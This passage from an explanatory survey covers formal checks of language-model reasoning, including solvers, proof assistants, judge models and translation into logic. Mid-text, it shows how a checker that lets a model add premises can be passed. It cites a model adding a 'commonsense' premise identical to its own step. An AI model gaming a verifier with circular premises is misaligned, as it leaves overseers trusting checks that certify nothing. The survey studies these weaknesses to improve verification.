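The "at most 15" example shows how this could happen. Suppose the search for support finds the lower limit on Charlie's age. The claim is still ungrounded, but the published algorithm keeps both the new premise and the claim. The established formulas then imply that Charlie is both at least 17 and at most 15, so VeriCoT would report the two remaining steps as contradictions, although both are correct. PROOF-R1 avoids this problem by leaving out rejected conclusions.

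Premises can also pass a consistency test even if nobody could believe all of them. Feng and colleagues give a medical example about whether connexin hemichannels, pores in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The model first generated an argument that the pores let large therapeutic molecules through. VeriCoT reported a contradiction, because one premise was that the pores admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and another was that these therapeutic molecules are heavier than that.

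The model then rewrote its reasoning around a particular kind of channel, Cx43, and the new version passed. Its formulas include these claims:

- Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.
- Any molecule that can enter a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons.
- Every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons.
- Every macromolecule can enter every Cx43 channel.
- At least one Cx43 channel exists.

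Under these claims, any macromolecule would have to weigh both more than 1,000 daltons and at most 1,000. The claims are still consistent, because they can all be true if no macromolecules exist. Adding the premise that at least one macromolecule exists would expose the original conflict.

### Running computations and judging the rest

VeriCoT and PROOF-R1 translate every inference into logic. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) does this only for the parts a program can easily run, and gives the rest to a judge model.

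In the VeryTrace system, one model first reads the problem without seeing the chain of thought, and lists the starting facts, the assumptions and the constraints that any solution must respect. A second model then uses this list to convert the chain of thought into structured steps. Making the list separately is meant to prevent a constraint from being left out because the reasoning violates it. It does less to keep out convenient assumptions, because the second model is also instructed to add any assumptions that the chain of thought makes.

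VeryTrace then divides the checking as follows:

| Part of the reasoning | Example | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| References between steps | A step cites only earlier steps | Program |
| Computation | x = 2 × 15 | Program |
| Constraint written as a formula | A robot's position is never [2, 3] | Program |
| Constraint in words | One rule of a game takes precedence over another | Judge model |
| Assumption | Moving north increases the y-coordinate | Judge model |
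| Deduction | A claim follows from two earlier claims | Judge model |
| Conclusion | The answer follows from the established claims | Judge model |

For a computation, the program evaluates the expression and compares the result with the value in the step. If the expression gives 42 and the step has 35, the step fails. The program also tracks values that change, such as a robot's position, and tests each executable constraint after every step.

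For a deduction, VeryTrace gives the judge model the cited premises, the claim and the name of one of four patterns, and the judge decides whether the claim follows. Three of the patterns resemble PROOF-R1's rules. The fourth, "direct deduction", covers anything that does not fit the others, so a step can skip any amount of reasoning if the judge accepts it. VeryTrace uses the judge even for simple logic that a solver could settle, such as whether Alex lacks access because he is not a manager.

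This division works better for some material than for others. A program handled 80.7% of the checks on computations in competition mathematics, but only 2.8% in CLUTRR, a set of stories that test reasoning about family relationships. A chain passes only if the program and the judge both approve every part they check, so approval of a chain about such stories depends almost entirely on a model's judgment. Zhong and colleagues plan to add solvers or proof assistants to handle more of the deductions.

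### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT and VeryTrace check a finished chain of thought and can send the errors back for the model to revise. By then, later steps may already depend on a mistake. PROOF-R1's checker also works on a finished list, which is why the untrained model could go on to cite its rejected conclusion about Jayceon. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each claim before the model writes the next one.

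They mainly use logic puzzles, such as one in which Alice, Bob and Carol have different pets and live in houses of different colours. The model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "DEDUCE: Bob, color, Blue". A program keeps a table of the options that remain for each person. When it accepts this claim, it crosses out blue for Alice and Carol. If a person has only one colour or pet left, the program fills it in. If a claim uses a crossed-out option or leaves somebody with no option, the program rejects it and sends the model a description of the error.

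The program contains the rule that no two people share a colour or a pet, but not the puzzle's clues. It can therefore test only whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted. In Usmanova and colleagues' transcript, the model's next claim, that Carol's house is green, is correct. If the claim had been that her house is red, the program would have accepted that too and set Alice's house to green. It would then have rejected the true claim that Alice's house is red. The published procedure has no way to withdraw an accepted claim, and the standard message to the model is "Correct deduction accepted", even when the claim is merely consistent.

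SymStep accepts any claim that is neither entailed nor contradicted. PROOF-R1 rejects such a claim, and VeriCoT looks for premises that would support it. Checking early saves work only if the checker catches the bad steps, and SymStep misses those that do not contradict the table.

One version of SymStep also gives the model hints by pointing it to the undecided entry with the fewest remaining options. In a test on six puzzles, the model solved all of them with hints but no reports of contradictions. Much of SymStep's benefit may therefore come from directing the model to the next entry rather than from catching its errors.

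Checking during generation also requires the model to write every claim in a form the program can read, whereas checking afterwards can start from ordinary prose and ignore detours that the answer does not use. PROOF-R1's steps are already formal, and its entailment test needs only the current step and the conclusions accepted so far. So a program could run that test after each step, as SymStep does, and only the trace would have to wait until the model has reached an answer.

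## Whether the formula says what the sentence says

An executor cannot tell whether a formula means the same as the original prose. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With its names shortened, this is a statement for the proof assistant Lean:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is at least 3. A Lean statement can look like this theorem with x, y and z ranging over all natural numbers. Lean compiles it without an error, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

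Somebody would probably notice this mistake, because Lean would reject every attempt to prove the statement. A mistranslation that is true is harder to spot. Suppose the translator correctly requires x, y and z to be positive but writes n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Only a person who compared the statement with the theorem would see that the other exponents are missing.

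### Why the executor cannot compare them

A translation is faithful when its formula means what the sentence means. A solver can compare that formula with a second one by looking for a situation that makes one true and the other false. But this tests faithfulness only if the second formula is itself faithful to the sentence, and somebody would have to check that.

In mathematics, logical equivalence can be a poor test of whether two statements mean the same thing, even when one of them is a trusted reference. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because a prover that can prove each one separately can also prove it from the other by ignoring the assumption. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stronger prover therefore lets more unrelated pairs through. Under two of the paper's four prompts,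 a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements with different meanings. *SemantEq* therefore audits the proofs as well, and the audit accepted none of the 104 mismatched pairs. The problem matters less for formulas about Alex's access, since "Engineer" and "Access" are arbitrary labels and the solver has no theorems about them.

When a translation is wrong, a valid derivation can answer a different question from the one the writer asked. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call the result a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a prediction without a certificate would not.

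*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of hard logic puzzles in Chinese, includes an example of this. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to count the situations allowed by a set of rules about escrow payments. One rule protects a frozen amount from early withdrawals. In one attempt, the model's code enforced the minimum balance only where there had been an early payment, and the solver counted 63,092 situations. In another attempt, the code always enforced the minimum, and the solver counted 55,002, the reference answer. This mistake is easy to make because the rule's wording is about withdrawals.

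### Statements that are hard to read

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Saying that "the proof is checked in Lean" would be misleading, because the checked proof is of the corollary rather than the paper's main theorem.

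Buzzard recommends asking four questions about such code, the first of which is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. An expert can usually answer this quickly for a short statement like the one about Fermat. It is much harder when the statement depends on definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not yet contain. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

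The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. They include definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not reveal a definition that is too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

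### How translations go wrong

Ordinary sentences are shorter, but people and models often mistranslate them too. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two collections of English sentences paired with formulas, which researchers use as answer keys. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO entries and 42% of 100 MALLS entries, whose formulas come from GPT-4. Some FOLIO entries are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong formula makes the whole entry count as wrong. The team roughly estimates that 18% of single sentences in FOLIO have wrong formulas.

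A program can detect some of these errors, such as a missing bracket. But 88 of the 117 faulty FOLIO entries were well formed and had the wrong meaning.

Some formulas drop a condition. A FOLIO story about a school club has a rule for young members who want to further both their academic careers and their educational opportunities. The original formula included only the careers. Dropping a condition from the "if" part makes a rule cover more people, so a solver may draw conclusions the story does not support.

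Other formulas add something that is not in the sentence. One conclusion in the same story is that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows. Its formula also includes the claim that she belongs to the club, and it uses a new predicate, "Perform", where the premises have "PerformOftenIn". A solver treats these names as unrelated, so no premise could have established the conclusion. The correct verdict was "uncertain" anyway, so the error did not make the answer key wrong.

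The right parts can also be in the wrong order. "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" became a formula in which every relaxing vacation includes both, which reverses the "if". With quantifiers, the order determines the scope, meaning how much of the formula each sign governs. "Some pets are not mammals" should be

∃x (Pet(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x))

If the "not" moves to the front, the formula means that no pets are mammals:

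¬∃x (Pet(x) ∧ Mammal(x))

### Sentences with two defensible readings

Sometimes two different formulas are both reasonable. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the sentence "Every student read a book". The students may have read different books:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

Or there may be one book that they all read:

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries to be ambiguous. Their examples include these:

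| Sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds | A pet could be both | No pet is both |
| Some pets are not mammals | At least one is not | At least two are not |
| The cube is red | There is a red cube | There is exactly one cube, and it is red |
| A child has a mother | Every child has one | A particular child has one |
| An organisation is non-profit if it meets certain conditions | Meeting them is enough | Every non-profit also meets them |

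Whether a sentence is ambiguous is partly a matter of judgment. The two reviewers initially disagreed on this question for 10.2% of the FOLIO entries and 13% of the MALLS entries.

When a sentence is ambiguous, a checker that tests only one reading can give a verdict that the writer would rightly dispute. For example, the inference from "every student read a book" to "the students have a book in common" is valid only if the premise means that they all read the same book. A solver can test both readings. If the verdicts agree, the ambiguity doesn't affect whether that step is valid. If they differ, only the writer or the context can settle which reading applies.

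### Translating back into prose

One common safeguard is round-trip translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a version in which a model translates each formula back into prose and then that prose into a new formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They were equivalent for 135 of 144 requirements, and for all 144 after one round of repairs.

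This catches formulas whose content changes when they are translated into prose and back. But the solver compares one formula with another, and the check doesn't use the original sentence after the first translation. The reversed formula about vacations would become "relaxing vacations include beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", which translates back to the same reversed formula, so the check would pass despite the mistake.

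Clark and Katz measured how often this happens, using correct formulas and copies with one deliberate error. On short, simple sentences from a set of logic problems called ProofWriter, a round trip accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas, but also 78% of the corrupted ones. On much longer sentences, it accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. Their models were small and old. Stronger models would garble less, but could still reproduce an error already in the formula.

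A judge model can instead compare the formula with the sentence directly. In the same tests, the best small judge approved 98.8% of the correct formulas for the long sentences, but also half of the corrupted ones. Brunello and colleagues got more useful results from a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, which wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. They use such verdicts to decide what a person should review first. In their simulation, where the model also proposed corrections, a reviewer who made no mistakes had to inspect about 20% of the FOLIO entries to bring the collection to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% when starting from the original formulas and reviewing them in random order.

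### Comparing independent translations

Two separate translations are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a disagreement between them suggests a mistake in at least one. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish bad translations from bad reasoning. It translates each chain of thought into Prolog twice, once directly and once from a stricter restatement that spells out the hidden assumptions in each step. If the two programs differ substantially, or if a small rewording that fits the text makes a failure disappear, the system attributes the failure to the translation rather than the reasoning.

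The system's share of translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero over three rounds of feedback. However, Cui and colleagues count only Prolog syntax failures, so the drop does not show that the remaining programs have the right meaning. The same model also writes both programs, which makes shared misreadings more likely. A chain can pass if all its steps succeed in just one approved version, so a flawed argument has two chances to pass.

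The HyperLogic team used two models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each translated the same puzzles, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert in logic, with help from an AI agent, then reviewed the translations. The results for the audited questions were:

| Expert's finding | When the answers agreed | When the answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations correct | 58.7% | 9.5% (same answer in different notation) |
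| One translation needed correcting | none reported | 81.1% |
| Both translations needed correcting | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| The puzzle was ambiguous | 14.3% | 4.2% |

A disagreement nearly always had a real cause. Agreement was much weaker evidence, since in over a quarter of these cases both translations needed correcting. Some of those corrections may not have changed the answer. But the two models read the same difficult text, followed the same instructions and used the same modelling library, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

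The team therefore also looks for concrete situations where the formulas and the text disagree. To find missing rules, a program generates situations that the formulas allow, and a checker looks for a sentence in the puzzle that rules one out. If a translation of the Alex example omitted the fact that Alex is not a manager, the program could generate a company where he is one, and the checker could point to the sentence that the translation left out.

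To find invented rules, the program instead removes one rule and generates situations that the rule had excluded. Suppose the translator had added that only engineers have access. Without that rule, the program can generate a company where a cleaner has access. The premises don't forbid this, so the translator invented the rule. Judging whether a particular company fits the text is much easier than judging whether a formula means the same as a sentence. But the checker judges only a sample of situations, and a model may misjudge those too.

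### Testing candidates and asking the user

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that translates sentences about code into formulas. Because the code exists, Monty can run it to get more information about each candidate formula.

The example concerns ArrayList, a kind of list in the programming language Java. The sentence to translate states that if an element is inserted at a valid position, it will be there afterwards. A model writes five candidate formulas, and Monty checks them in two ways.

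First, it tests whether each formula compiles, whether evaluating it ever crashes, and whether it holds when the code runs on automatically generated inputs. One candidate has a stray bracket, and another crashes when the inserted element is "null", Java's marker for a missing value.

Monty also gives each candidate a conformance score for how well it matches the sentence. A model describes the formula in prose, and a judge model checks whether every clause of the original appears in the description and vice versa. The score runs from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight attempts and discards candidates below 0.6. In the example, one formula requires the position to be less than the length of the list, which excludes adding an element at the end. It scores 0.525, so Monty discards it.

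Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate formula that passed the tests and the best-scoring one that failed them, because the sentence may not be true of the code. It then looks for an input for which the two formulas give different results, which in this example is null. The user says whether the intended claim holds for that input, and Monty picks the matching formula.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. They mainly report precision, the share of returned formulas that are equivalent to a reference. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder, precision rose from 75% to 91.6% on the largest set of tasks, and from 64.1% to 85.2% on 39 human-written sentences, mostly because Monty withheld doubtful formulas. On the human-written sentences, the model's first attempt was right 25 times and wrong 14 times, while Monty returned 23 right formulas and 4 wrong ones. Stronger models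 had less to gain. GPT-5.5's precision rose from 88.5% to 95.6% on a subset of the tasks.

The conformance score is a weak signal by itself. It would rank a random right candidate above a random wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions to the user are largely untested, because a program that knew the reference formula answered them in place of a user, and only a few tasks reached that stage with a correct candidate still available.

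Monty did worst on 66 sentences whose claims were deliberately wrong or misleading. Only 5 of the 22 formulas it returned with Qwen2.5-Coder were faithful, compared with 38 of 62 with the stronger GPT-oss. Liu and colleagues suspect that models are biased towards formulas that look valid. This would be a serious problem when checking a chain of thought, because the check is meant to find false steps. If the translator corrects a false step, the resulting formula passes and the executor cannot detect the error.

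Prose has no code to run, but the final question can still be asked. A solver can find a situation where one candidate formula is true and the other is false, and a program can then ask the writer in plain words, "If every student had read a different book, would your sentence still be true?" The answer helps only if one of the candidates is right. If both omit the same condition, asking about situations where they differ won't reveal the omission.

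### Deriving the readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz's program, FOL-Proof, checks a language model's formula without asking a language model for the verdict. It works out the sentence's possible meanings with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. Fixed rules turn each meaning into a formula, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. A formula for either reading of "every student read a book" passes. FOL-Proof rejects a formula only after trying every reading it can handle, and otherwise abstains.

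It correctly judged all 2,000 of Clark and Katz's long test sentences, half of which were paired with a corrupted formula. But it covers only a limited range of English, and they prepared separate conversion rules for each collection of problems. When they required approval for every sentence in a ProofWriter problem, the system answered only 25.5% of the questions, though all of those answers were correct. The grammar also permits readings that a speaker would rarely intend. FOL-Proof accepted some formulas that turned "some A is not B" into "no A is B".

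### Reasoning over the sentence itself

Natural logic avoids translation by working on the words of the sentence. It replaces one word or phrase at a time and tracks how each replacement affects the truth of the whole. If the winner was a poodle, the winner was a dog, because "dog" is more general. Replacing "poodle" with "cat" instead contradicts the original sentence, since nothing is both. Negation reverses the direction of inference, so if nobody saw a dog, nobody saw a poodle.

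ProoFVer, a fact-checking system that Kekatos and colleagues describe, uses this method to compare a claim with evidence. It produces a list of replacements, each labelled with the relation between the old and new wording, and computes the verdict from those labels by fixed rules, so the reader can see what the verdict depends on. On examples with altered facts, it did 13.2 percentage points better than the next best model. However, a language model supplies the labels, and a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict.

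Replacing words handles a narrower range of claims. It works well when a claim closely resembles its evidence, but it does not suit claims that involve counting, adding or comparing. Checking "Inflation fell by more than three points between the first and third quarters", for example, requires looking up two figures and subtracting them. The method is also awkward for arguments that combine several premises. The last step of the proof about Alonzo derives "he does not harm animals" from "he either helps animals or harms them, but not both" and "he helps animals", and neither premise can be turned into that conclusion by swapping words.

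Kekatos and colleagues point to systems that translate claims about numbers into formulas, but within a narrow subject. One of them, VeriFin, uses an SMT solver to check financial claims against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

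## Premises, exceptions and vague terms

Even a perfect translation covers only what the writer wrote, and writers leave many premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write out the premises of 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources. Models had written about half of the arguments. Each argument had about eight premises, and on average 41% of these were unstated. The share ranged from 36% to 52% across sources and was highest in the short arguments of a 2010 debating handbook.

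Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) explain in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* that leaving out what the audience already accepts saves time but also helps doubtful claims go unnoticed. They cite research on Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not object to implied claims, such as that the left would open the borders. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, people objected immediately.

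### If any premise is allowed

A solver cannot find a missing premise by itself. In VeriCoT, a language model supplies it. Suppose the model may supply any premise that is consistent with what the chain of thought has already established. It can then get almost anything through:

1. Take any chain whose formulas can all be true together.
2. For each step, supply a premise identical to the step.
3. The premise is consistent with the earlier formulas, because all the formulas in the chain are consistent with each other.
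4. The premise entails the step, because the two are the same formula.

If premises can be added freely to support each step, any chain of reasoning that doesn't contradict itself passes. A chain that contradicts itself still fails, because no consistent set of premises entails all of its steps. Passing the solver's check therefore shows only that the chain is consistent, which is also true of many false stories.

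A premise may also repeat the conclusion less obviously. "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023" also passes if the premises include "anyone born in 2005 is at most 15 in 2023", or a premise like Carroll's C, which states that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true.

One of the chains that Feng and colleagues present as verified contains a repeated premise. It answers a question about tax law: Alice paid Bob $3,200 for farm work in 2017, so does section 3306(c)(1) apply? The first step includes the claim that the section covers anyone who does farm work:

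∀x (FarmWork(x) → Covered(x))

The model supplied exactly this formula as a premise, with the label "commonsense", and the step passed.

The premise is also false. Section 3306(c)(1) of the US Internal Revenue Code excludes farm work from "employment" for unemployment tax purposes, but the exclusion generally does not cover large employers. An employer counts as large if, in that year or the year before, it paid farm workers at least $20,000 in cash in any quarter or employed ten or more of them on each of 20 days in different weeks. The model's answer, that the section applies, matched the reference answer because $3,200 is far below the $20,000 limit.

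### Who vets the premises

The value of the check therefore depends on who decides which premises to allow. VeriCoT can use a judge model for this, though the step is optional. If a premise comes from a document, the judge decides whether the document supports it. If it comes from common sense, the judge decides whether it is acceptable in context. Feng and colleagues also had the judge decide whether each common-sense premise was necessary for its step. These are the shares of premises it approved:

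| Problems | From a document: supported | Common sense: acceptable | Common sense: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA (tax law) | 93.5% | 83.9% | 77.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 87.3% | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| ProofWriter (logic problems) | 96.4% | 90.5% | 77.4% |

These figures are based on a model's ratings of premises that a model wrote. They also apply to single premises, and an argument may need several. If a tax argument needed five common-sense premises, each with an independent 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only 42% of the time.

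A solver can test whether a premise is necessary, but not whether it is acceptable. When a premise repeats the step, asking a judge whether the premise is acceptable amounts to asking whether the step is true, so the formal check adds nothing to the judge's opinion. The judge may also lack necessary information. In the tax example, the reference text supplied with the question stated only that the section applies to agricultural labour, so a judge relying on that text would have had little reason to object.

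Another safeguard is to require each supplied premise to fit a known pattern of argument. Pastor and Oostdijk did this with 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. In one common pattern, an action is wrong, somebody did it, and so that person deserves condemnation. In a tweet demanding jail for an official who mandated a "useless" vaccine, the unstated premise is that such a mandate is wrong. Annotators had to name the pattern, which limited what they could add, and fill in enough premises to entail the conclusion, which ensured that none was missing. They still disagreed about whether a tweet contained an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise) at all, with agreement of 0.516 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

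### Conclusions that new facts can withdraw

Many unstated premises are true only in normal circumstances. "Engineers have access" may mean that they usually do. A reader can then reasonably conclude that Alex, an engineer, has access, and withdraw that conclusion on learning that the company has suspended Alex's account. Researchers call such conclusions defeasible. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, describes it as non-monotonic, meaning that new information can invalidate a previously supported conclusion.

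Adding premises cannot undo an entailment. If all engineers have access and Alex is an engineer, it follows that Alex has access. Adding the premise that Alex lacks access makes the premises contradict each other, but the conclusion still follows from them.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, adds rules that apply only if no known fact blocks them. For example, a rule might let us conclude that an engineer has access if nothing we know rules that out. If we learn that Alex is locked out, the rule no longer applies to Alex, and no contradiction arises.

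Two default rules can conflict. Suppose engineers normally have access, contractors normally don't, and Alex is both. Applying either rule blocks the other, so the logic permits two sets of conclusions, one in which Alex has access and one in which he doesn't. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

Argumentation frameworks, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, work with whole arguments and record which ones attack which. Consider these three:

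- A: Alex is an engineer, so he has access.
- B: The company suspended Alex's account, so he lacks access. (Attacks A.)
- C: The suspension ended on Friday, so it no longer matters. (Attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and defeats B, which means A is accepted too. A program can work this out for much larger sets of arguments, and *ArgGYM* uses one to generate problems and check the answers. But the program needs the arguments and attacks as input. It cannot check whether the suspension ended on Friday, or whether the list omits another argument against A.

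Another option is to write the exceptions into the rule. *LOGicalThought* (2025) includes test statements of the form "rule unless exception". A statement counts as entailed if the evidence shows that the exception is false, and as contradicted if the exception is true. The second label depends on what "unless" means. A translator might turn "Alex has access unless his account is suspended" into "if his account is not suspended, Alex has access". In first-order logic, that formula is true whenever the account is suspended, so a solver would report it as entailed. To get a contradiction, the formula must also state that a suspension removes access, and whether the writer meant that is a matter of interpretation.

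### Samples, causes, analogies and competing reasons

Some arguments support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, even in normal circumstances. An inductive argument generalises from cases. For example, all 50 engineers checked so far have access, so the next one probably does too. The premise doesn't entail that the next engineer has access, because that engineer could be an exception.

As Ryu and colleagues explain, adding a linking premise like Carroll's C makes any such argument valid. But a solver will then pass a generalisation whether it is based on one engineer or 50, because all the uncertainty is in the added premise, which the solver takes as given.

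Requiring validity can also distort an argument. Ryu and colleagues examined an earlier program that rewrote arguments until a solver accepted them. All of its results were valid, but it had misrepresented 80.6% of the inductive arguments as deductive ones, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion.

Probability theory suits induction better, because it can express how strongly the cases support the conclusion. Under Laplace's rule, we start as if we had already seen one engineer with access and one without. After we see 50 more, all with access, the probability that the next one has it is 51/52, or 98%. Someone who expected most engineers to lack access might start as if they had seen one with it and ten without, which gives 51/61, or 84%. A program can check both calculations, but not which starting point is right or whether the 50 engineers are typical of the rest.

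Fixed rules classified respiratory infections poorly in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026). A language model extracted each patient's symptoms and history, and a reasoner applied diagnostic criteria to them. This method scored 0.145 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, while models that saw a few examples and answered directly scored 0.979. The extraction worked, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, and the rules did not contain the statistical patterns needed to tell them apart.

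To check a causal argument, a program also needs a causal model, which combines probabilities with a diagram of what influences what. Suppose thefts at an office fell after the company introduced badges, and a manager concludes that the badges caused the fall. A program can use a causal model to estimate the effect of the badges, but someone has to draw the diagram. If half the staff also started working from home that month, leaving this out of the diagram may make the badges appear to explain the whole fall.

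The manager might then argue by analogy that badges will also reduce thefts at a second office. A default rule ("what works in one office normally works in a similar one") or a probability can express this argument, but somebody must still judge which similarities matter. The offices' size and layout may be relevant, for instance, but the colour of their walls probably isn't.

*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only in combination, from convergent premises, which each support it independently. "All engineers have access" and "Alex is an engineer" are linked, since both are needed to conclude that Alex has access. "Badges reduce theft" and "badges help in a fire drill" are convergent reasons for buying badges, and deciding whether to buy them means weighing these reasons against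 the cost and the loss of privacy.

None of these reasons entails a decision, and an entailment test cannot count two reasons as stronger than one. An argumentation framework can handle them if someone ranks the arguments, and a scoring formula can if someone assigns weights. Two people who agree on all the facts may still choose different weights if one cares more about privacy.

### Vague terms

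Some rules are easy to apply once we know whether their terms fit the case, but it can be hard to decide whether they fit. Under another part of section 3306 of the Internal Revenue Code, meals from an employer do not count as wages if "it is reasonable to believe" that the employee can exclude them from taxable income. A translator can represent this condition faithfully with a predicate for reasonable beliefs, and a solver can apply the rule, but the formula does not determine which beliefs are reasonable.

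Sadowski and Chudziak's system divides the work along these lines. A language model decides whether each term applies and gives its justification, and an ontology reasoner then applies the rule. One of their tests uses the rule against hearsay in US courts, which covers an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Two of the cases show why the terms are harder than the rule:

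- Susan told a friend that Tom was in town, and the friend testifies to this in order to prove that Tom was in town. This is hearsay.
- Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. A party offers this to prove that Arthur knew English. It is not hearsay, because the point would stand even if Mary were innocent.

Sadowski and Chudziak also tried a version in which the model applied the rule itself, after making the same judgements about the terms. These are the average F1 scores for eleven models, as percentages:

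| Task | Reasoner applies the rule | Model applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether evidence is hearsay | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Deciding whether a scientific text applies a given method to a given task | 88.9% | 80.4% |
| Deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical trial's entry criteria | 74.5% | 54.6% |

The reasoner made almost no difference on hearsay. The rule is only a short list of conditions, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whether each one holds.

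The large gain on clinical trials does not show that the logic there was hard, because the model had already judged whether the statement follows from the criteria, and the rule added little to that judgement. Sadowski and Chudziak think the extra step gave the model another opportunity for error.

The division of labour is useful even where the reasoner does not improve accuracy, because the system records every judgement about a term. A lawyer who disagrees with the result can find which judgement to dispute.

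A solver can sometimes show that a vague term doesn't affect the conclusion. Suppose a contract requires "reasonable notice" and the landlord gave 60 days. If everyone agrees that the minimum is between 14 and 30 days, a solver can confirm that the notice was reasonable for every minimum in that range. With 20 days' notice, the conclusion would depend on the exact minimum. This method doesn't work when people disagree about what the standard should measure. One person may call a rent fair because it matches the market, while another may call it unfair because the tenants cannot afford it.

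### Unstated facts: false or unknown

A checker also needs a policy for facts that nobody mentions. Prolog treats them as false and Z3 treats them as unknown. The choice made no difference to Sadowski and Chudziak's results, because their rules require only that every condition on a list hold. If a condition is missing from the record, the rule does not apply under either policy.

Rules with exceptions are different because the answer can depend on whether unstated facts count as false or unknown. The tax question about Alice mentions one worker and $3,200, but not whether she had other farm workers or what she paid them. If unstated facts count as false, she had no others, and the exclusion applies to Bob's work. If they count as unknown, she might have paid others $20,000 in a single quarter, so we can't tell whether the exclusion applies. Under the full text of the law, the reference answer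 is right only if unstated facts count as false.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, describe how the two policies work when a checker must either accept or reject a claim:

| Evidence about a part of the claim | Unstated facts are false | Unstated facts are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | Accept this part | Accept this part |
| Contradicts it | Reject the claim | Reject the claim |
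| Does not mention it | Reject the claim | Accept this part |

An entailment test has a third verdict, "neither", for the bottom row. A checker that must answer yes or no cannot distinguish a claim the evidence supports from one it merely does not contradict.

The team then tested models on false claims whose most prominent part is true. In one example, a breast cancer trial accepts only Japanese women with a certain type of tumour larger than 2 cm. The claim states the tumour's type and size correctly but adds that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". Both policies reject this claim because the evidence contradicts it.

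All eight commercial models in the main comparison, none of them still current, accepted such claims more often than ordinary false ones. GPT-5.4 did relatively well, rejecting 94.1% of ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 88.7% of such claims. For claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%.

Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that the models tend to check only the most prominent part of a claim. Instructing Gemini to reject anything unsupported made it catch more of these claims, but also reject more true ones. Listing the relevant facts for the models did not reliably help, but explaining how the facts fit together did, at least for trials and tables.

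A solver does not overlook qualifiers, because it takes every part of a formula into account. But a model that overlooks "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background" when it judges a claim may also leave the phrase out when it translates the claim into a formula.

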